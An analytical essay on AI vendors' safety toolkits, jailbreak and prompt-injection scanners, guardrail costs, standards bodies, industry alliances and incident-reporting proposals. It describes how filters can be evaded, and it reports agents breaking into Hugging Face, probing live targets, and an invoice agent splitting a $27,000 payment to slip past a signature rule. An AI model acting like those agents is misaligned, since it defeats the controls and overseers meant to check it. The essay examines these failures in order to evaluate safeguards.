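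One of the simplest measures is the statistical parity difference, which is the share of one group that gets a favourable decision minus the share of another. If a bank's model approves 40 percent of women and 60 percent of men, then

difference = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20.

The bank can bring this score to zero either by approving more women or by turning down more men. The score doesn't depend on whether the loans are good for the people who receive them.

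Lee and Singh (2021), in *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, used interviews and a survey to compare six toolkits with what practitioners needed. According to Thirunahari's slides on the paper, the gaps were mostly practical. The toolkits didn't fit well with other software, the documentation was thin, and practitioners wanted more complex algorithms, all of which a vendor could fix in the next version.

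For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng and colleagues (2022) listened to 11 practitioners think aloud while working with toolkits and surveyed 56. In one group of seven participants, five recast their problem to suit the toolkit. For instance, someone who wants to predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital might instead predict whether the stay will exceed a week, because many fairness measures need a yes-or-no outcome. Five people is a small number, but the pattern fits Cohen, March and Olsen's garbage-can model, in which the available solution determines how the problem is defined.

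In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Eleven already knew Fairlearn, nine knew AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness. Those ten then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second, similar task.

Twelve of the 30 participants took the toolkit at face value, either running every fairness measure it offered without asking what each one meant or calling a model satisfactory once some number looked right. This was much more common among beginners (6 of 10) than among the most experienced (2 of 11). One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". The toolkits also did some good. The beginners had hardly thought about fairness before the tutorial, but afterwards they discussed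 which groups their model might treat badly and how to correct it.

Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits made people more or less likely to think about other harms, such as whether a hospital should use a model for this purpose at all. So the study doesn't support the strongest fear about toolkits, that people forget whatever the toolkits don't measure. It isn't strong evidence against that fear either, because the interviewers kept asking about harms, and some participants said the conversation had influenced them more than the software. The participants who chose measures to suit the case had mostly learned about fairness from researchers or colleagues in other fields, so a toolkit may do less damage where people can debate its use with others.

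*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) examines 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates. Technology companies produced 16 of the 27. Most of the toolkits present ethics as technical work for data scientists and imply that data scientists have the power to change whatever they find wrong. Fairlearn's documentation calls fairness "sociotechnical", meaning that it involves people and institutions as well as software, but Fairlearn mainly supports technical work. Many toolkits advise developers to consult the people a system will affect, but hardly any explain how to find those people or what to do if a manager would rather ship the product.

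Wong and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so it can't show how common the pattern is among all toolkits. The study also doesn't show a clear divide between companies and their critics. One of the few toolkits with a substantial non-technical method, a "community jury" of affected people, came from Microsoft, and Madaio was working at Microsoft Research when the paper came out. Microsoft would hardly have published either the method or the criticism if it were determined to keep such questions out of view.

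Another reason these older toolkits don't easily fit a simple commercial explanation is that they are mostly model-level tools. They measure what a model does and sometimes change how developers train it. A vendor that only wanted to draw attention to permissions and sandboxes would not have started there. The commercial benefit was more indirect. For example, Google's What-If Tool fits into Google's own machine-learning software, and Amazon sells bias measurement as part of its SageMaker service.

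### What the newer tools test for

Most of the newer free tools are for language models. Those that look for weaknesses are called scanners, and they pair attackers with evaluators. An attacker sends the model a hostile message, either from a fixed collection or one that another model writes on the spot. An evaluator checks whether the attack worked by searching the reply for certain words or having another model judge it. The user gets a report of the attacks that succeeded.

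Nvidia's scanner is garak and Microsoft's is PyRIT. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced Nvidia's scanner, presents it as a tool for security staff who know little about machine learning. The scanner seems to have begun as a personal project of Leon Derczynski, the paper's first author, and the paper still linked to Derczynski's own code page. Nvidia therefore probably took over a tool that a specialist had already thought worth building, which fits the expertise explanation better than a plan to create demand.

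Other tools restrict a model while it is in use. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a set of filters comparable to Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. IBM's Granite Guardian is a family of small open-weight models for the same purpose. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks an agent's actions against a policy before they take effect.

| Tool | Failures it tests for or blocks | What it would struggle to represent |
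|---|---|---|
| garak (Nvidia) | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks, malware generation, invented code, prejudice | Harm without a hostile message |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, attacks over several turns, hateful or violent replies | Goals that no attacker supplied |
| NeMo Guardrails (Nvidia) | Harmful content, off-topic conversation, jailbreaks | A harmless-looking message with a harmful effect |
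| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Social bias, violence, profanity, sexual content, jailbreaks, answers that the source text doesn't support | The reason for a model's answer |
| Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft) | Actions that break a written policy | Harm that the policy permits |

A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to produce output its safety training was meant to prevent. The right-hand column describes the tools as they are usually shipped, though a user could extend some of them with enough effort.

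The invoice agent that split a $27,000 payment into three would do well on nearly all of these tests. It could resist every hostile message garak sent it. Its three payments contain nothing offensive, stay on topic and break no written rule. To catch it, a tester would have to simulate a deadline, a signature rule and an absent manager, then have an evaluator add up the payments. PyRIT might support such a test, since its users can rewrite the instructions for both the attacker and the evaluator, but people who rely on the tests that come with a tool won't think to write it.

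Tools already exist to test whether a model behaves badly without an attacker, so vendors can't say that nobody knows how to do it. In October 2025 Anthropic released a free tool called Petri, in which one model acts out situations with the model under test and another scores the transcript for deception and similar behaviour. Anthropic sells models, so it too has given away a test that suits its business. Scores from such tests are, however, harder to trust than a list of successful jailbreaks.

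Toolkits favour failures that are easy to score, and commercial interest isn't needed to explain why. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and catalogued 390 tools from many kinds of organisation. They found plenty of tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but much less to help auditors discover harms nobody had listed yet or get anyone to act on a bad result. Software is good at repeating a measurement, and most people who write software for auditors, whoever employs them, have written tools that do this.

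### How well the scanners measure

Scanners can give widely different results even for the failures they cover. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and a scanner from the French company Giskard against four language models. The researchers work for Fujitsu, which makes computers but none of these scanners.

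| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Share that succeeded against GPT-4o, by the scanner's own count |
|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 8% |

A company testing GPT-4o in 2024 would have thought it fairly robust if it used Giskard, but would have been alarmed if it used garak. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the scanners send different prompts. Garak uses fixed collections of attacks from published research, which were more effective than most of the attacks other models generated during testing. But readers can learn little about a model from a single scanner's figure unless they know how strong the attacks were.

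The evaluators also make mistakes. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts. In the worst case, garak's evaluator had a 37 percent error rate in detecting successful attacks. It once missed a jailbreak because it searched for a name followed by a colon, and the model had left out the colon. PyRIT, whose evaluators are language models, was the most reliable of the four, but it still passed one reply that refused a request in the first half and granted it in the second.

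These figures are for the late 2024 versions of the tools, which developers have since changed. The problem they reveal is likely to last longer, because word matching takes little compute but misses context, and a model that judges another model can misread its instructions.

Coverage is also uneven within a tool. Brokman and colleagues counted 3,947 prompts in garak, of which 2,852, or 72 percent, were in a category meant to draw out prejudice about things like ethnicity and religion, and only 252 were about harmful code. Prompts of a single kind are easy to produce in bulk, so these counts are a poor guide to what Nvidia considers important. But anyone who averages the results over all prompts will mostly be measuring prejudice.

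Garak works with NeMo Guardrails, so a user can scan a model with and without Nvidia's filters and compare the results. This comparison is useful, and it can also help Nvidia sell its filters. It shows the benefit of adding a guardrail but omits the alternative of training the model further, which Nvidia used to recommend.

### Nvidia's safety recipe

Nvidia's 2025 recipe for agent builders combined both approaches, with tests before and after the training. *Safeguard Agentic AI Systems with the NVIDIA Safety Recipe* reports that the training raised "product safety" from 88 to 94 percent and "product security" from 56 to 63 percent, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Nvidia calls these gains 6 and 7 percent, but they are percentage points.

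The safety figure covers harmful content, such as violent, sexual or harassing text. If it is the share of acceptable replies, the training halved the share of bad ones, from 12 to 6 percent, which is a better result than "6 percent" suggests. Nvidia used two sets of test questions, each with its own model as judge. One set and its judge were Nvidia's, and the other set and judge came from the Allen Institute for AI. The outside test makes the result more credible, but Nvidia gives only one combined figure, so readers can't see whether the gain was as large on that test.

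The security figure is easier to misread. Nvidia ran garak and calculated the share of probes, or groups of attacks, on which the model "performs above average". A score of 63 percent means that the model was above average on 63 percent of probes, not that it resisted 63 percent of attacks. It could be above average on a probe and still fail most of the time, if other models fail more often. The score could also fall without any change in the model, if the average model improved.

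Nvidia's post begins with the risks of more autonomous agents and lists goal misalignment first. The two figures it reports come from tests for offensive text and for resistance to manipulation, and an agent that badly misunderstood its task could get full marks on both. A hurried reader could easily think the figures address goal misalignment, which neither measures. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in their own Nvidia experiments.

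Nvidia says it stopped actively maintaining the recipe on 22 April 2026, about a month after it previewed OpenShell. It now recommends one product to scan models for weaknesses before release, NeMo Guardrails to filter them in use, and a third product to generate safe training data. These directly replace the recipe's testing and filtering but not its further training of the model, which customers can still do with Nvidia's general training software.

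Nvidia may have dropped the model-level step because few people were interested in it. The project's code page had only 39 stars, the equivalent of bookmarks, in the spring of 2026, and a customer who wanted filters for a chatbot probably never wanted to retrain a model. It is less clear that Nvidia dropped the step because guardrails bring in more money. A guardrail needs computing for as long as the model is in use, while training happens once, but the recipe called for eight of Nvidia's H100 or A100 data-centre chips, so Nvidia had some reason to keep promoting it.

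### A filter is not a wall

Nvidia was more careful in describing a newer free tool, NVIDIA-labs Object Oriented Agents, or NOOA. It is a Python framework for building agents that act by writing and running Python code. NOOA inspects the code before running it and blocks certain modules from loading. On the project's page, Nvidia warns that these checks are "not a containment boundary". They catch common mistakes but can't stop code designed to escape, because Python has too many ways to reach a computer's files for advance inspection to block them all.

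The warning is specific and prominent, and in it Nvidia admits a weakness in its own software. Nvidia tells users to run NOOA's agents inside a container, a virtual machine or OpenShell. The first two are generic technologies available elsewhere, so the advice is less of an advertisement than it could have been. NOOA's fifteen authors include Derczynski and Razvan Dinu, who helped to write NeMo Guardrails. The warning seems to reflect their expertise, since people who have spent years building scanners and filters know how filters fail.

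A similar warning applies to guardrails in general. A guardrail that recognises 95 percent of hidden instructions is valuable against a fraudster who sends one invoice, but it mostly just delays one who can send a thousand different invoices and needs only one to succeed. Against the second fraudster, the firm has to rely on limits that hold whatever the model outputs.

### What a free guardrail costs

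Guardrails use computing power, so a vendor that sells computing can profit from giving them away even if no new customers buy agents as a result. This benefit is separate from the one in the earlier toy calculation, where free safety software attracted more customers.

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), and two guardrail models with 8 billion parameters each process all of the main model's input and output. Nvidia offers two guardrails of this size, one for harmful content and one for keeping to the topic. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word).

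- Main model: 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token
- Two guardrails: 2 × (8 + 8) billion = 32 billion operations per token
- Extra arithmetic: 32 ÷ 140 = 16 ÷ 70, or about 23 percent

This calculation assumes that each guardrail reads every token exactly once, but a guardrail might check only the user's messages or reread a long conversation at every step. It also ignores the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Chips process text faster when they read it all at once than when they write it token by token, so guardrails, which mostly read, should add less than 23 percent to the bill.

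The result also depends heavily on the main model. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the main model used 10 billion of its 70 billion, the same two guardrails would add 160 percent. They would add about 2 percent alongside a model that used 700 billion.

The code of NeMo Guardrails is free, and Nvidia also lets developers use the packaged version, which it calls a microservice, without charge for research, development and testing. Regular business use of the packaged version requires a licence that costs $4,500 per graphics chip per year, VentureBeat reported at its launch. Nvidia says customers need a licence for every such chip in the machine that hosts the software. A firm with an eight-chip server would therefore pay $36,000 a year at list price, even if the guardrails used only two of the chips. NVIDIA's *Pricing* lists a lower rate of $1,125 for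 universities and members of its start-up programme, and shows that some of Nvidia's chips come with a five-year subscription, which otherwise costs $18,000. Buyers of those chips get the software at no extra charge, which makes the hardware more attractive.

Nvidia's guardrails can still be worth buying. Stopping one fraudulent payment of $27,000 would cover most of the year's licence. Nvidia has also tried to limit the extra computing. Kari Briski, a vice-president at Nvidia, told reporters at the launch that companies used to guard their models with larger ones. In Nvidia's early tests, the new small guardrails added only about half a second of delay. Nvidia also claimed "50% better protection", but VentureBeat doesn't report what that percentage measures.

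At the launch, around the start of 2025, Briski also said, "It's not just about guard-railing a model anymore", and spoke of guarding the total system. This was more than a year before agents broke into Hugging Face, and Nvidia already expected to sell to firms that run agents.

### Why the tools are worth having anyway

The best argument for vendors' open-source toolkits is that outsiders can check them. Brokman and colleagues found garak's missing colon because Nvidia publishes the code and garak records every prompt, reply and verdict. They could check Microsoft's and Meta's scanners in the same way. A bank that buys a closed safety product has to trust the seller's figures, as many of Amazon's customers presumably trust its claim of "up to 99% accuracy".

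The scanners also work on models from other companies. The Fujitsu team used them on models from Meta, Cohere, OpenAI and Mistral, and none of those companies could stop it from publishing an embarrassing result. Small firms and universities can run the same tests as a large lab. Users can also add to the scanners. Nvidia decides what comes in the garak package, but it can't stop a researcher who thinks garak neglects some kind of failure from writing a new probe and offering it to everyone else.

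Free tools need maintainers. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 fairness projects on GitHub and found that developers maintained some much better than others. Vendors can pay engineers to maintain a tool for years, which few academics can do, but they can also stop, as Nvidia did with its safety recipe. The recipe's open licence still allows others to continue developing the code.

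Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set minimum standards for the scanners. If a scanner's evaluator were too inaccurate on some kind of failure, the scanner would no longer count as a test for that failure, even if it came with thousands of prompts. Someone would have to set the accuracy threshold and decide which kinds of failure the standards cover, and the companies that make the scanners would have strong views on both.

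## Who sits on the standards bodies and industry alliances?

Safety tests matter much more once a law or contract requires them, but someone must first specify which tests are acceptable. Standards committees do this for governments, and companies do it among themselves through industry alliances. Platform vendors belong to nearly all the bodies that write rules for AI, but their membership explains less about what those bodies work on than one might expect.

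### How a draft comes to define safety

The EU's AI Act treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk, so the software must, among other things, reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy. The Act doesn't give a number or a way to measure it. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill such gaps, and they gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. Experts on the committee draft a standard, national standards bodies vote on it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows this "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

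The seller may ignore the standard and prove some other way that its software is accurate enough, but few sellers will, because that costs more and the result is less certain. Employers' lawyers will also start asking for the standard by its number. After a few years, the committee's text will define "accurate enough".

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias Baked In*, a count of JTC 21's members by employer. The group found that 55 percent of the 143 people it counted worked for companies or consultancies. Microsoft and IBM had four people each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

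Those thirteen are about 9 percent of the committee. The rest of the 55 percent are consultants and people from other companies, so the count is good evidence that business dominates JTC 21 but much weaker evidence that platform vendors do. The count also doesn't show who wrote the text, and one full-time employee who brings a finished draft may influence it more than ten members who attend when they can. The members don't make the final decision either, because the national bodies cast the votes.

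The case for having vendors on such committees is strong because they know what their machines can do. Without advice from people who build operating systems, a rule that an agent must not be able to alter its own logs may demand something impossible or trivial. Vendors will also have to implement the result, so they notice early when a draft makes no sense. And they can pay people to sit through years of meetings. The EU pays for a few groups that represent consumers, workers and the environment to take part, but those groups have no vote.

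However, the complaint is partly about questions that aren't technical. Measuring a screening program's accuracy is a technical problem, but deciding how many good applicants it may wrongly reject is a judgement about who should bear a risk, and an engineer at Microsoft has no special knowledge of that. People writing a standard for an "appropriate level" have to settle both questions, usually in the same paragraph.

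JTC 21 is also late. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed standards to skip a final vote if an earlier one had gone well. This saves time but gives more influence to the few people in the drafting groups. The set was still incomplete in late 2026. On 7 May that year, the EU's Council and Parliament had provisionally agreed to move the deadline for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the *AI Governance Handbook*. Companies that sell such systems gain sixteen months from this, but the standards could be late without anyone deliberately stalling, because volunteers are slow to reach consensus on a new subject.

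The Commission, not vendors, chose JTC 21's subject. It asked for standards on high-risk systems, covering matters such as data, logs, human oversight and quality management, so JTC 21 writes about systems and the organisations that run them. The Act deals with general-purpose models separately, through a code of practice that independent experts drafted. JTC 21's focus on systems is therefore not evidence that vendors have moved attention away from models.

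### Five other bodies

ISO/IEC SC 42 is the international counterpart of JTC 21. National delegations vote, and many of them include company employees. The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses the risks and reviews its own work. A buyer can't learn from the certificate how any particular model behaves.

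MLCommons is a consortium best known for measuring how fast chips run AI. Its members include Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Google and Microsoft. Its main safety product, AILuminate, tests models, although a group like this could be expected to care about systems. AILuminate sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades the replies. Like the scanners, it would miss the split payment, though it does examine the model's behaviour.

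The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel, IBM and PayPal as its top sponsors. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic also joined at the start. Intel lists three original workstreams: tracing where AI software comes from, preparing security staff for AI, and developing practices and risk assessments for AI security. The coalition later added a fourth, on agents. Google has since given the coalition the risk map from its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which assigns model builders no responsibility for preventing rogue actions. If the coalition keeps Google's division of responsibility, the rest of the industry could adopt it.

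The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with much help from frontier labs. Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data. OpenAI contributed a format for instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are top-tier members alongside Anthropic and OpenAI.

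The US standards agency NIST is different because the government funds it and anyone can respond to its requests. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued the request that Amazon answered with its "security box". The request mentioned models that pursue misaligned objectives without any attacker, which is a model-level problem, but Amazon gave a system-level answer. The center started a wider initiative on agent standards the next month.

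| Body | Who takes part | Who pays | What its output mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Experts sent through national bodies | Mostly their employers | Systems and organisations |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National delegations | Mostly their employers | Organisations |
| MLCommons | Chip makers, cloud companies, labs, academics | Member companies | Models |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Vendors, labs, security companies | Sponsors | Systems and security practices |
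| Agentic AI Foundation | Labs, cloud companies, software companies | Member companies | Systems |
| NIST's work on agents | Government staff, with public comments | US taxpayers | Systems, with questions about models |

A body's membership doesn't reliably predict whether it works on models or systems (last column). A consortium with many chip makers produced the model test, while labs that sell models contributed most of the founding projects to a body that works on systems.

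What competitors need to agree on may better explain what industry bodies work on. A protocol that connects agents to tools is useless unless both sides adopt it, so rivals have to meet. A lab can change how it trains a model without a rival's consent, and training methods are trade secrets. Industry bodies will therefore tend to work on systems even if no member is trying to steer attention there. This explanation is more innocent than commercial interest. It also differs from expertise, since the labs know plenty about training but still don't share that knowledge in these groups.

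### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia pushes ahead with security alliance for AI openness* lists 36 partners besides Nvidia, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palantir and Hugging Face. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) noted the next day that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the partners.

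The list has since more than tripled. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the launch post, listed 122 organisations by October. It calls all of them "inaugural partners", although most joined after the launch. Amazon, Intel and the French lab Mistral are among the additions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are still absent, and so are AMD, Arm and Apple. Microsoft and IBM each appear more than once, because Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat. The list includes a few non-profits, such as Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, but no universities, government agencies or consumer groups.

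Most of the growth came within ten days of the launch, which suggests that joining requires little of members. Some members have also contributed technical work. HPE works on a way for agents to prove their identity cryptographically, Microsoft offers a system of agents that searches for software bugs, and Nvidia contributed its NOOA framework.

In the post, Nvidia argues that "real AI safety and security depend on the full agent stack", which it contrasts with "whether model weights are open or closed". The stack includes identity, permissions, harnesses, guardrails, logs and evaluation. This is also an argument about open-weight models, because if safety depends mainly on the layers around a model, it matters less that anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Nvidia concedes that people can misuse open models, but asks policymakers to treat them as "defensive assets, not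 liabilities" and warns against blanket restrictions.

*AI security has to be built in the open*, the home page of the Open Secure AI Alliance, puts the point more directly: "Much of the AI safety conversation has focused on the model alone." The next sentence begins "But security depends on the full system", which changes the subject from safety to security. The claim about security is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that people concerned with safety have studied models too much, since the split payment could happen even if every layer around the model were secure.

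The page then divides the stack into seven layers. The model's role is to "reason, generate, predict, and explain". Rules, enforcement, containment and trusted hardware have their own layers. Alignment mechanisms appear once, in a list of things that should be open and testable, but have no role in the description of the model layer.

Governance was the alliance's weakest part at launch. It had no public charter, independent board or explanation of who paid for it, which was awkward for a group warning against dependence on a few providers of closed models. The launch post doesn't mention dependence on one chipmaker, although the alliance's site now says that open models will spread competition to "chips, applications, and services".

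On 2 September Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* presents this as a way to keep a single vendor from steering it. The alliance now has neutral rules, which addresses much of the complaint about ownership, but Nvidia and its partners had already set its agenda. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Nvidia-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the alliance's stated scope in July already included runtimes, identity, permissions and isolation.

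The Linux Foundation's security work also depends on company money. In March 2026 the foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). Nvidia wasn't among the donors, so no single company's money explains what the foundation does.

The labs outside the alliance still work with Nvidia on security. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all back Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Akrites repairs flaws in widely used open-source software. The alliance differs from Akrites in its position on open models. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic stayed out because of worries that open-weight models could be weaponised. He wanted mandatory safety testing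 for all models instead.

John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are "trying to establish industry standards before governments step in". The timing of Nvidia's launch fits that explanation. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) notes that the White House was considering limits on Chinese open models that week, and Nvidia and others had signed the industry letter supporting open weights days earlier. But the Hugging Face break-in was equally recent, so the timing is consistent with both commercial interest and a response to events. Lawmakers can also write an existing industry standard into law, which may be better than passing a law that nobody knows how to apply.

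### SAFE and the flight recorder

The alliance's most concrete proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, a system for reporting AI incidents. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened to public comment on 4 August.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the terms. Members would report an incident if an AI system got into somebody else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it wasn't allowed to. They would also report some near misses. They would keep the prompts and records of the agent's steps and permissions. SAFE would get a confidential first report within four business days. A public preliminary report would follow within 30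 days where appropriate, and an account of the repairs within 90. Customers whose data may have leaked would be notified within 72 hours, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

The draft is strict for an industry trying to avoid rules. It requires a company to report regardless of intent, even if the company believed its agent was in a simulation. That clause describes the summer's incidents almost exactly. It would embarrass the labs more than the companies that wrote it, but Hugging Face, one of the drafters, was a victim and had good reason to want it.

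The best argument for SAFE in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) comes from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs. Ordinary software flaws get an identifying number and a patch, but when an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be nothing to patch. If an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, the attempt never makes the news. Krell thinks these near misses are the most valuable thing to collect.

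A thousand records of agents testing their limits would also help researchers study why models do it. SAFE's reviews would cover models and human operations as well as software, which comes close to system safety in the older engineering sense. But its planned products are mostly for people who run systems: machine-readable policies, detection rules, recommended configurations and incident-response advice. Only the reusable tests clearly apply to models as well.

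The reporting triggers also depend on boundaries being crossed, so SAFE will learn mostly about break-ins. When the invoice agent split its payment, it stayed inside its own firm's systems and exposed nothing. None of the three triggers covers that case, so the firm would report it to SAFE only if it fell under the rules for near misses.

Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation safety reporting system, with the harness as the agent's "flight recorder". NASA's system collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, and the American aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Flight recorders are part of a separate system, accident investigation, in which a government board has legal power to demand the data. SAFE offers no such waiver and has no power to demand data. Companies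 that report get no protection from lawsuits, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

Without either, SAFE relies on goodwill. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia vice-president, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people want to share. That may be true of the alliance's members, but Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, aren't among them. If they stay out, SAFE will often receive the victim's logs but not the model developer's, which a researcher would need to find out why the agent acted as it did.

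### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The six companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, a team to monitor those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

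The Accord did not include dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

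The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Alignment here means staying out of other people's systems, which is about as narrow as Jensen Huang's use of the word in September. After a summer of break-ins, the government didn't need Nvidia to give it this idea. But a company could meet a requirement worded like this with a sandbox and a monitor, and Nvidia had launched both the day before the signing.

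So far, the companies themselves look likely to write the January standards. The White House said they had committed to "having in place minimum internal standards" and named no outside body to draft or approve them. Each company could write its own standards, and its auditor would then check whether it had followed them. A careful lab with demanding standards might fail such an audit while a careless one with easy standards passed.

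The Accord also doesn't define who may do the assessments or what independence requires, as Desai (2026), the head of an auditing firm, objects in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help to design a company's controls and then certify them, or agree to a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the objection is right. O'Brien and Miller raised the same problem when seven companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration in July 2023, noting that nobody had said who would audit them. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Nvidia in a second group that joined those promises two months later.

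Several bodies could supply a common standard. SC 42 already has one that auditors know, but it mostly covers whether a company manages AI in an orderly way. NIST has the staff and no product to sell, but the administration may see a standard from a government agency as too much like regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The Open Secure AI Alliance has members ready to write a standard, but only two of the six signatories belong to it, Nvidia and SpaceX (through its AI business). Anthropic declined to join the alliance because of open-weight models and would be unlikely to accept its standard.

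The distinction between models and systems will matter to whoever drafts the standards. A standard could require a company to show that its agents can't reach external systems, which Nvidia's platform is meant to help with. It could also require evidence about what a model tries to do when nobody has told it that a system is off limits. Nvidia has fewer products to sell for this second requirement, and labs face more risk from what the evidence might show. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. If it does, the minimum standards that six companies adopt in January could become the first draft of a law.

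## Which safety proposals do these companies oppose?

When a vendor warns about a risk and sells the remedy, commercial interest, expertise and recent events explain the warning about equally well. A vendor's opposition to a proposal is better evidence of its motives, especially if its own engineers could carry out the proposal. Since 2025 the AI industry has argued over whether to verify chips' locations, limit open-weight models, and slow development at the frontier labs. Nvidia or its trade association has opposed all three, while other companies have been less consistent.

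### Why chips are a possible point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the case for compute governance. Governments can control chips more easily than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count them and work out how much computing they do. Very few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

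A government could use control over computing power to see who is training large models, steer computing towards some uses and away from others, or enforce rules. The most controversial way to enforce them is to build chips that stop working if the owner breaks the terms of a licence. Sastry and colleagues warn that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and would miss dangerous models that need little computing. Several of them worked at OpenAI, but none worked for a chip maker.

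### Checking where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the bureau responsible for enforcement has too few resources to trace smuggled chips through many countries and companies. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to make the location of advanced chips verifiable.

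One method is a ping. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip licensed for Singapore answers a server there within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres from that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip has been moved, because networks are often busy. But a smuggler can't make the reply arrive early without extracting the chip's key and answering from somewhere closer.

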